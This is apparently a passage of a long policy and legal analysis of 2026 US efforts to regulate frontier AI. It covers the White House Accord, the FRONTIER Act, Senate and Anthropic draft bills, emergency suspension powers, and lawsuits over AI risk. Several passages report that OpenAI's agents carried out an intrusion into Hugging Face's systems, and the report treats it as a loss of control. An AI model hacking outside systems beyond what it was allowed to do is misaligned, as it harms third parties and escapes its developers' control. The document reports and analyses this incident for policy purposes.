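3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three groups and oversees the repairs.

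On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They will therefore choose their auditors before agreeing on the standards the auditors are supposed to apply.

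On paper, the Accord covers some conduct that state law misses. It applies during training, and its clause on unintended hacking describes the Hugging Face intrusion, which California officials decided was not reportable. But the reports go to the company's own board, not to the government or the public. The Accord also neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

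No agency can fine a company for breaking the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law may one day make sense. Meanwhile, state law allows partial enforcement, because California's attorney general can hold a large developer to these promises if it copies them into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53.

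Five days after the signing, Trump announced a group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due by about the start of February 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal bill on 23 July. It came from a 269-page draft on broader AI policy, which they split so that each part could go to the right committee (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

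The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's compute threshold and most of its definition of catastrophic risk, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but closes two of the gaps in SB 53. It adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the listed causes, so it can cover a criminal who gets malware from a model and runs the attack personally. It also makes any loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

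A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were good enough, which no American state requires.

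To meet the standard for "good enough", a developer need only reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking account of the risk's probability and size. On a simple calculation, a model that brings $10 billion a year in benefits could carry almost a 1-in-50 yearly chance of the $500 billion loss used in earlier examples, which is an expected loss of just under $10 billion a year. A court deciding a negligence case would ask whether an inexpensive safeguard could have halved that risk. The bill's definition doesn't require that question, although the under secretary could add it by regulation.

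The under secretary could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms make smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

The emergency power belongs to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has several steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, usually after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent, the order comes first.
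2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. A final order requires a full written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

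Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by distilling the model.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes their plan as it stood in mid-September. Developers would owe a duty of care, which would bring back the general standard of reasonable care that Newsom vetoed in SB 1047. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test products. The negotiators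 had not settled how much power the government would have to block a release, or how far the courts would have to be involved.

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing an AI safety bill before disagreements put it on hold. Newsquawk, relaying a Punchbowl report in *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, attributes the delay to Anthropic, which wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to halt models. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

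Anthropic then circulated its own draft, which leaked on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out the draft's main terms. Developers would hire independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Only the Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

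| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | Unsettled: a model the government considers unsafe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, loss of control or a cyberattack |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | Unsettled, but federal courts may have a role | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
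| Remedy | Suspension or restriction of development, release or internal use | Blocking a release, as well as demands for proof of reasonable care and government testing | Suspension of release or use, including internal use |
| Effect on state law | Displaces state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Displaces state laws on certain AI risks | Displaces state laws in the same three areas, and apparently some state powers to suspend models |

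Other members of Congress have proposed narrower or more drastic measures. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a working way to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### How would anyone prove that a catastrophe is imminent?

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both use the word "imminent", but the word may not have the same meaning in both. In the FRONTIER Act, "present or impending" describes the risk, not the harm. A risk can be present today even if any disaster would be years away. Courts have read environmental law this way. In *Dague v. City of Burlington* (1991), a case about a polluting landfill, a federal appeals court held that a danger can be imminent even if harm is not about to happen, provided the risk already exists.

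On that reading, the secretary could act as soon as a model gave novices real help with a pandemic virus. A developer would object that "imminent" then adds almost nothing to "catastrophic risk", and that Congress must have meant something by the word. A judge could reasonably agree and would then want evidence about timing.

Such evidence hardly exists for biological attacks. In Righetti's hypothetical future, AI raises the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic to 1.05 per cent, or about 0.26 per cent over a 90-day order. The government would have to call a catastrophe imminent when, by its own figures, it would almost certainly not happen before the order expired. Yet the expected number of additional deaths over those 90 days would be about 3,000. These figures cover all models and attackers together, so the case against any single model would be weaker still.

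Timing is easier to prove once agents are inside somebody else's network, but an order may then come too late, because a cyberattack can be over in less than the 72 hours that an evaluator has to report. The Hugging Face intrusion would have been a difficult case even with full information, because the earlier warning signs inside OpenAI fell far short of $1 billion in damage. Afterwards, Commerce could have argued that the intrusion revealed a risk of something much worse. Neither text requires the damage to have happened, but a judge would still have to accept a forecast of it.

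Anthropic's draft apparently makes the government's task harder in other ways. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who reads the draft as requiring Commerce to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, with no deference from the court. The judge would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer and others, but Calvin found no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

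### Should the bar be so high?

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, and compared the proposed procedure to emergency rules on workplace and chemical safety. The casualty and damage figures came from California law, but he accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed".

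The fear of abuse is reasonable, given what happened in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, concedes that the emergency and rulemaking powers are the ones a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse. The FRONTIER Act is open to such abuse because courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A repeat of June's 18-day restriction could therefore begin and end without a judge examining the evidence.

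However, a high bar may not prevent this kind of abuse. The FRONTIER Act would stop all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model by other means because of an *imminent catastrophic* risk. An administration that cited a lesser danger, such as a jailbreak, could argue that the ban did not apply and use export controls again. Cimino, too, said that Anthropic's draft would leave export controls in place. If so, officials could still improvise restrictions with export controls when the draft's open, reviewable process proved too difficult to use.

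Critics of the high bar say it treats an irreversible danger like an ordinary one. Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He adds that an evaluator chosen and paid by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Bullock warns that without licensing, evaluators will compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome review. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or about AI-powered fraud.

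A mistaken pause of a few weeks would usually do far less harm than a mistaken refusal to act, which favours a lower threshold for short or limited orders. The argument for a lower threshold is much weaker for an indefinite ban, which could do great damage if the forecast behind it was wrong.

Neither proposal makes this distinction properly. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary restrict a single use of a model or require a particular safeguard, but even an order to switch on a filter for biological questions would need a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have tools for closing safety gaps earlier. A demanding test for a complete shutdown would be easier to justify if the government could use milder powers on weaker evidence.

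### What the states would give up

All three proposals would displace some state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. The exception for general laws probably protects California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI.

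In return, the bill would impose duties stricter than the states' in several respects. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the reporting and audit rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the administration in Washington. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how well a new federal office does its job, and the states could not add stronger rules if it did badly. Bullock called the discussion draft that preceded the bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it was harmful overall because it preempted more state law than the bill does.

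Anthropic's draft would take more power from the states and offer them less in return. Bullock says it grants almost no rulemaking power. Calvin says it would also stop states from enforcing laws or court decrees that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company said in June that Congress should not override state law without a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Critics including Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, say the draft does not meet that standard. Cimino promised to revise the preemption language and said some members of Congress won't support a bill that leaves the states unrestrained.

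A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) instead asked the Senate for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act may be moving in that direction. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to a new summary Trahan issued on 19 November, the bill would let more protective state laws stand.

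### Prospects in the next Congress

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic wanted preemption to pass while Republicans still controlled Congress.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Some Republicans also want rules, but Trump has said that existing powers are enough, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights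 on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that new rules will be hard to pass.

Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need the votes of four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

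## Why have courts declined to judge AI's danger to humanity?

While Congress debated its bills, several plaintiffs warned federal judges about the dangers of AI. The judges set these warnings aside without deciding whether the danger was real. One complaint was too long and muddled to assess, one plaintiff could not show that he personally faced an imminent injury, and in a third case the danger had little to do with the legal claims.

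### "Not a town hall meeting"

In June 2023 anonymous plaintiffs filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in California. They said the company had trained its models on the private information of millions of internet users and disregarded the "catastrophic risk to humanity" its products posed. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, they compared AI to a plane that more than half of surveyed experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. They asked the court to freeze further development of the products and commercial access to them until OpenAI had set up an independent council to approve their uses and added safeguards, including some to stop the technology from surpassing human intelligence.

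The remedy the plaintiffs sought did not match the injury they alleged. They said OpenAI had taken their personal data, and a court that agreed could order the company to pay for the data or stop using it. An order halting AI development to prevent extinction would have required a separate legal claim about extinction.

The plaintiffs' law firm, Clarkson, brought another case that year with the injury firm Morgan & Morgan. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed that case, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, on 24 May 2024. *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now* (Brittain, 2024) reports that his ruling on the 204-page complaint was two pages long. Chhabria wrote that distracting allegations made it almost impossible to tell whether the legal claims were adequate. For example, the complaint included more than three pages on copyright but no copyright claim. He accepted that AI "may well give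 rise to grave concerns for society", but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

Chhabria let the plaintiffs file a shorter complaint, and their lawyer promised one. The dismissal was based on how the first complaint was drafted, so it left open how dangerous AI is and whether someone with a better-drafted complaint could sue over those dangers. The following year, a judge in Hawaii quoted the town hall remark in a case mainly about AI's dangers.

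### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer in Hawaii, spent two years asking state legislators to create an office of AI safety and to act on AI's risks before any harm appeared, but the bills died early. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt explained that he wanted a pause in Hawaii, rather than a permanent ban, until OpenAI adopted measures it had endorsed, such as devoting 20 per cent of its resources to alignment and safety research.

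In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed all five of Hunt's state-law claims on 17 September 2025: public nuisance, breach of the public trust, defective design, failure to warn and negligent design. The public trust claim failed because that doctrine obliges Hawaii's government to protect natural resources and places no duty on a private company. The other four failed because Hunt lacked standing, the legal right to bring them.

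Standing comes from Article III of the Constitution, which allows federal courts to decide only actual "cases" and "controversies". A plaintiff has to show three things:

1. Injury: the plaintiff has suffered, or will imminently suffer, a harm that is concrete and personal.
2. Causation: the harm is fairly traceable to what the defendant did.
3. Remedy: a court order would probably prevent the harm or make up for it.

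Hunt's case ended before anyone presented evidence. The judge assumed that the facts he alleged were true and asked whether they would be enough.

**Injury.** Hunt alleged that AI could eliminate professional jobs, disrupt tourism, misrepresent Hawaiian culture and spread misinformation. The judge quoted eight such passages and emphasised the "could", "may", "might" or "potential" in each. She wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" for an injunction, and that these harms depended on a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities". They were also too general and would affect Hunt no differently from anyone else in Hawaii.

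Hunt replied that his expertise in AI safety set him apart, and cited decisions of Hawaii's supreme court. The judge answered that federal standing rules are stricter than Hawaii's. She relied partly on *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which a plaintiff tried to stop the United States from launching nuclear missiles on the basis of computer warnings. The appeals judges in that case called the plaintiff's computer expertise irrelevant.

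None of the eight passages was about extinction or a pandemic, and the closest any came to describing a catastrophe was a remark that AI might affect defence infrastructure. Hunt had recounted AI executives' warnings at length, but the injuries he listed were mostly economic and cultural. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on how a court would treat a plaintiff who alleged, with evidence, that a particular model was likely to help someone kill him.

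**Causation.** OpenAI also challenged causation but focused on the remedy, and the judge found causation inadequate without giving separate reasons. Causation would be a serious obstacle in any misuse case because the attacker's decision comes between the developer's conduct and the victim's harm.

Hunt's proposed remedy was to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii. The judge pointed out that other companies with comparable systems could still operate there, and that Hunt had not explained how the order would solve the problems he described. For preventing a catastrophe, the order's limit to Hawaii is a bigger flaw than its omission of competitors, because a pathogen made in Nevada with ChatGPT's help could spread to Honolulu whether or not ChatGPT was available there.

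The judge thought Hunt might be able to fix four of his claims and gave him three weeks to do so. He filed an amended complaint with a new request for an injunction, and on 9 October the judge ordered OpenAI to respond (Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025)). Within a week, OpenAI argued that possible future harms were not an injury and that barring one company from the state would not prevent them (Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025)). No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling on the amended complaint.

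### Is the danger a political question?

OpenAI also made a broader argument under the political question doctrine, which keeps courts out of matters that the Constitution assigns to Congress or the president, and out of disputes that no legal standard can settle. MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) quotes the company's view that Hunt's grievances were policy issues, which a court could resolve only by "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests". The judge declined to rule on this argument because Hunt had already lost on standing and an amended complaint might make it moot.

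Hunt said publicly that he did not trust this president or this Congress with the decision, because they had done nothing. That would not persuade a judge, since Congress's inaction does not give the courts its powers. A better answer would have been that courts routinely decide whether products are defective. The appeals case that the judge cited on political questions, *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), concerned bulldozers that the American government had paid for as military aid to Israel. A ruling against Caterpillar would have condemned a foreign policy decision, and Hunt's suit involved no such decision.

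The strength of OpenAI's argument depends on what the plaintiff wants. A judge can decide whether a filter was defective and whether a careful company would have fixed it, but product liability law offers no standard for how quickly humanity should develop AI.

### Why the jury in Musk v. Altman did not hear about extinction

In a trial in the spring of 2026, Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and provided most of its early money, accused Sam Altman and others of breaking their promise to run it as a charity. The case was not formally about AI's danger to humanity, but Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as an expert on AI and wanted him to explain the ways it might cause human extinction.

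NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to allow such testimony on 30 April, before the jury came in. Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, said it was ironic to keep jurors from learning about scientifically accepted risks, and told her, "We all could die because of AI." Gonzalez Rogers replied that Musk was building a company in the same field. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, adding that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

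A federal judge can exclude evidence that does not help to prove a disputed fact, or that would distract jurors more than inform them. Jurors can decide whether somebody broke a promise to protect humanity without estimating how likely AI is to wipe it out. Still, Molo had a reasonable case for admitting some evidence of the danger, because OpenAI's founders had cited that danger to justify the charity.

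One of the judge's remarks went beyond relevance. She told Molo that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible", which suggests she doubted the extinction scenarios as expert evidence. No other comment in these cases comes as close to a judgement on the danger itself. But she also said "There are risks, sure" in the same exchange, and her remark concerned only what Russell could tell the jury.

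The jurors still heard about AI's dangers. Musk had already testified that AI "could also kill everyone". Russell told them that a winner-take-all race to build machines smarter than people was itself a threat to humanity, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He also discussed discrimination, lost jobs and chatbot users who slide into psychosis. Musk lost because he had sued too late. He argues in his appeal that nobody ruled on whether the defendants had done wrong, according to AI Productivity's *Musk Files Ninth Circuit Appeal After OpenAI Case Dismissed on Technicality*.

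### Would a "substantial risk" be enough?

Only *Hunt* tested whether someone can sue in federal court over AI's future dangers, and its reasoning on injury is open to criticism. The Hawaii judge required the harm to be "certainly impending" and never mentioned a looser test, "substantial risk" of harm. The stricter phrase comes from *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which the Supreme Court turned away lawyers and journalists who feared that the government would intercept their calls. The justices acknowledged in a footnote to that decision that they had sometimes accepted a substantial risk instead, and a year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, they treated the two tests as alternatives.

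The omission probably did not change the result, because Hunt had given no probability for any of his harms. The gentler wording did not help two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, which sued OpenAI over the use of their articles to train ChatGPT. *Federal Judge Grants OpenAI's Request for Dismissal in Copyright Infringment Case* (McGregor, 2024) reports that a New York judge ruled in November 2024 that they had failed to show even a substantial risk. They had no standing to claim damages or an injunction, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024).

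A privacy suit over Google's Gemini also failed on standing. The court refused an injunction because the plaintiffs could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature", as quoted by the legal blog Inside Class Actions. That reasoning would not defeat a plaintiff who feared an engineered pandemic, because the plaintiff could not disable a chatbot that someone else was using.

Appeals courts have sometimes let plaintiffs sue over very small risks. In *Village of Elk Grove Village v. Evans* (1993), judges in Chicago let a village sue over a radio tower that might slightly worsen flooding, and said that even a small probability of injury is enough if the court's order would reduce it. The best precedent for suing over a catastrophe is *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), a wildfire case in which judges in Washington reasoned that the more drastic the injury, the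 smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff has to show.

In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the same Washington court heard a challenge by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, to a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule gave each person roughly a 1-in-200,000 lifetime chance of a non-fatal skin cancer. Since the group had nearly half a million members, the judges inferred that two to four of them would get skin cancer, and they let the case go ahead.

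In Righetti's scenario for biological attacks, he estimates that future models would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year worldwide. Spread evenly over eight billion people for fifty years, that adds a risk of death of about 1 in 13,000 per person, roughly fifteen times the chance of skin cancer in the pesticide case.

But the comparison makes the AI plaintiff's case look stronger than it is. Righetti's models are hypothetical, and his figure covers all developers and all attackers. Skin cancers also strike people largely independently, so a large group can be fairly sure that some of its members will be victims, whereas an epidemic would harm many members at once or none. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people worldwide would kill about 156 of the group's half a million members, but even with the hypothetical models, about 99 years in 100 would pass without one, so the group could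 not say that any of its members would probably be harmed.

Later decisions have also made it harder to sue over a small probability of harm. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), the Washington court required both a substantially increased risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm with that increase included. Two years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court refused to let an organisation sue based on the statistical likelihood that some unidentified member would be hurt. A plaintiff with a credible expert estimate of the risk from a specific model would have a better chance than Hunt did, but probably still not a good one.

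The objection that everyone shares the danger is weaker. The Supreme Court has accepted that a harm can be both concrete and widespread, for example in *FEC v. Akins* (1998). It rejects abstract complaints, such as a citizen's wish that a company would behave better. A person's own death is a concrete and personal injury, even if the same event would kill many others.

### Climate change and the trouble with stopping one company

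Hunt's main answer on the remedy was *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which Massachusetts sued the Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency replied that American cars were too small a part of the problem for regulation to make a difference. The Supreme Court let the state sue, by five votes to four. It noted that American transport produced more than 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, and that regulators can reduce a problem without solving it completely. The majority wrote, "The risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real."

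The Hawaii judge set this precedent aside because Congress had given people a right to challenge the EPA's decisions, and someone with such a right does not have to meet all the usual standards for immediacy and remedy. She was correct that Hunt, a private individual, had no such statute to rely on. Massachusetts was also a state that owned threatened coastline, and the majority gave it special consideration for being a state. But the point about partial remedies does not obviously depend on these differences, and the judge did not discuss it separately.

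Whether the point helps an AI plaintiff depends on the kind of danger. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of disastrously losing control of a model. The combined risk is 4.9 per cent, and stopping one company reduces it to 3.9 per cent, much as cutting one source of emissions reduces the total. Now suppose the danger is a terrorist who needs a capable chatbot and could use any of the five companies' models. If one company is stopped, the terrorist can use a competitor's model, so the risk hardly changes. The Hawaii judge's objection is therefore strong against a suit over misuse, unless the defendant's model is well ahead of the rest, and weaker against a suit over loss of control.

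*Juliana v. United States* (2020), a later climate case, is more discouraging for AI plaintiffs. Twenty-one young people asked the courts to make the federal government phase out fossil fuels. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind judges in Hawaii and California, accepted that climate change was injuring some of them and that government policy may well have contributed. But it dismissed the case, two to one, because a judge could not design and supervise an energy policy for the whole country. A plaintiff could therefore prove that AI threatens humanity and still lose if the remedy would require a judge to run the industry.

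Standing rules can block even the federal government. In April 2026 the Hawaii district court dismissed a case in which the United States had tried to prevent the state from suing fossil-fuel companies. *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026) granted Hawaii's motion, which argued that the federal government lacked standing.

### The collider that was going to destroy the Earth

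In 2008, seventeen years before Hunt's lawsuit, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the Department of Energy in the same Hawaii court over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator about to start up near Geneva. They feared that its collisions might create a black hole, or a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. They asked the court to stop American participation until the government completed an environmental review.

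The judge dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* because the American contribution to the collider, about $531 million and less than a tenth of the construction cost, was too small to trigger the environmental law the plaintiffs relied on. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground, lack of standing, because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. It added that the United States did not control CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, so an American review would not have prevented the feared harm.

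This outcome complicates the distinction that the Hawaii judge drew in *Hunt*. Wagner and Sancho relied on a federal statute that requires the government to follow a procedure, and they still lost. If Congress gave citizens a right to demand a safety review of frontier models, plaintiffs would still have to show a believable injury and a defendant able to prevent it. The second requirement would be easier to meet in an AI case, because OpenAI controls its own models.

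The evidence is very different in the two cases. Physicists had a strong reason to think the collider safe, since cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies with even more energy for billions of years without destroying them. People have no similar reason to think AI safe, and several heads of AI companies have signed a warning about extinction. But courts decide standing before they weigh the evidence, so they can dismiss both cases in much the same words. This spares judges from holding a trial about every speculative catastrophe. It also means we can't use *Sancho* and *Hunt* to judge which danger is more serious.

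Even a plaintiff who has already been injured can struggle to get an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked could not get an injunction against chokeholds unless he was likely to be choked again. Hugging Face could clearly claim damages for the July intrusion, but by the same logic it might have to show that OpenAI's agents would probably attack it again before a federal judge would order changes to OpenAI's testing.

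### One man's ChatGPT account

Courts do act quickly on AI when the threat is specific. On 13 April 2026 Harold Kahn, a state judge in San Francisco, ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account blocked, four days after the man's former girlfriend sued under the name Jane Doe.

*Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (Edelson PC, 2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusion that he had cured sleep apnoea, and that he used it to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about Doe, which he sent to her family and colleagues. According to the application, OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and shut it down. OpenAI first rejected his appeal, then restored the account the next day and apologised for the inconvenience. Doe reported him in November, and the company allegedly called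 her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action that she could see.

The man later sent her family a death threat he had encoded with ChatGPT. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony charges, including communicating a bomb threat and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, then ordered his release on 8 April because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility. If the account is accurate, a person at OpenAI overrode a safeguard that had worked.

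Under California law, a judge deciding on a temporary order weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A strong showing on one makes up for a weaker one on the other. California courts can restrain a threatened wrong, so Doe could seek an order without waiting for the man to hurt her. Blocking the account did OpenAI almost no harm, and the company said it had already suspended the account.

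| | *Hunt v. OpenAI* | *Doe v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Who was at risk | Hawaii's residents in general | One woman and people close to her |
| Source of the threat | Future AI systems | One known user |
| Evidence | Expert warnings and forecasts | Voicemails, an encoded death threat and an arrest |
| Order requested | No OpenAI products in Hawaii until new safety measures are in place | Block one man's access, hand over his chat logs and warn possible victims |
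| Court | Federal | State |
| Result | Dismissed, with permission to amend four claims | Account blocked for about three weeks, chat logs handed over |

Whether a plaintiff can sue depends on the type of court as well as the facts, because Article III does not bind state courts, which set their own rules on who may sue. More recent plaintiffs have also based their claims on harm they say has already happened. California is suing over the Hugging Face attack, as Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports. The nonprofit LASST is suing over staff time and resources it says it lost to the attack, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

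Kahn granted only part of what Doe wanted. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the block was to last until a hearing on 6 May, and that OpenAI had to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that even this small order was too broad because it banned the man from using ChatGPT for any purpose. They cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept convicted sex offenders off social media. The law professor Eugene Volokh agrees in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the order raises serious free-speech concerns, partly because the man was not a party to the case and nobody heard his side. But Volokh thinks such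 an emergency order may be justifiable where another court has found someone dangerous and seriously ill. OpenAI could have closed the account on its own without raising any constitutional question, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies.

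## Can a court order AI development to stop?

No American court has yet ordered a company to stop developing AI models, or decided whether courts have the power to do so. Florida, eight other states and four nonprofits asked for such orders in 2026. They sued in state courts, where the federal standing rules that ended Tamlyn Hunt's case don't apply, and relied on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance that long predate generative AI.

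### The lawsuits

| | Florida | Eight states | Four nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 1 June 2026, with a motion on 28 September | 14 October 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Court | Circuit court, Highlands County | Each state's own courts | San Francisco Superior Court |
| Defendants | OpenAI and Sam Altman | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division |
| Main claims | Unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, defective design, public nuisance | Consumer protection, public nuisance | California's Unfair Competition Law, based partly on public nuisance |
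| Order sought on development | No new models without independent safeguards and approval | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | No model more capable than the company's best current one |
| Latest status | Motion pending in mid-November | No reported ruling | No reported ruling |

Florida's suit began as a case about ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and addicted children. The state seeks damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation and several permanent injunctions, none of which mentions new models.

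OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one count, about collecting children's data in breach of a federal privacy law, made the dispute a federal one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, Florida answered that it was suing only under state law and that OpenAI wanted delay. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal judge returned the case in September for lack of jurisdiction. The ruling decided only which court will hear the case.

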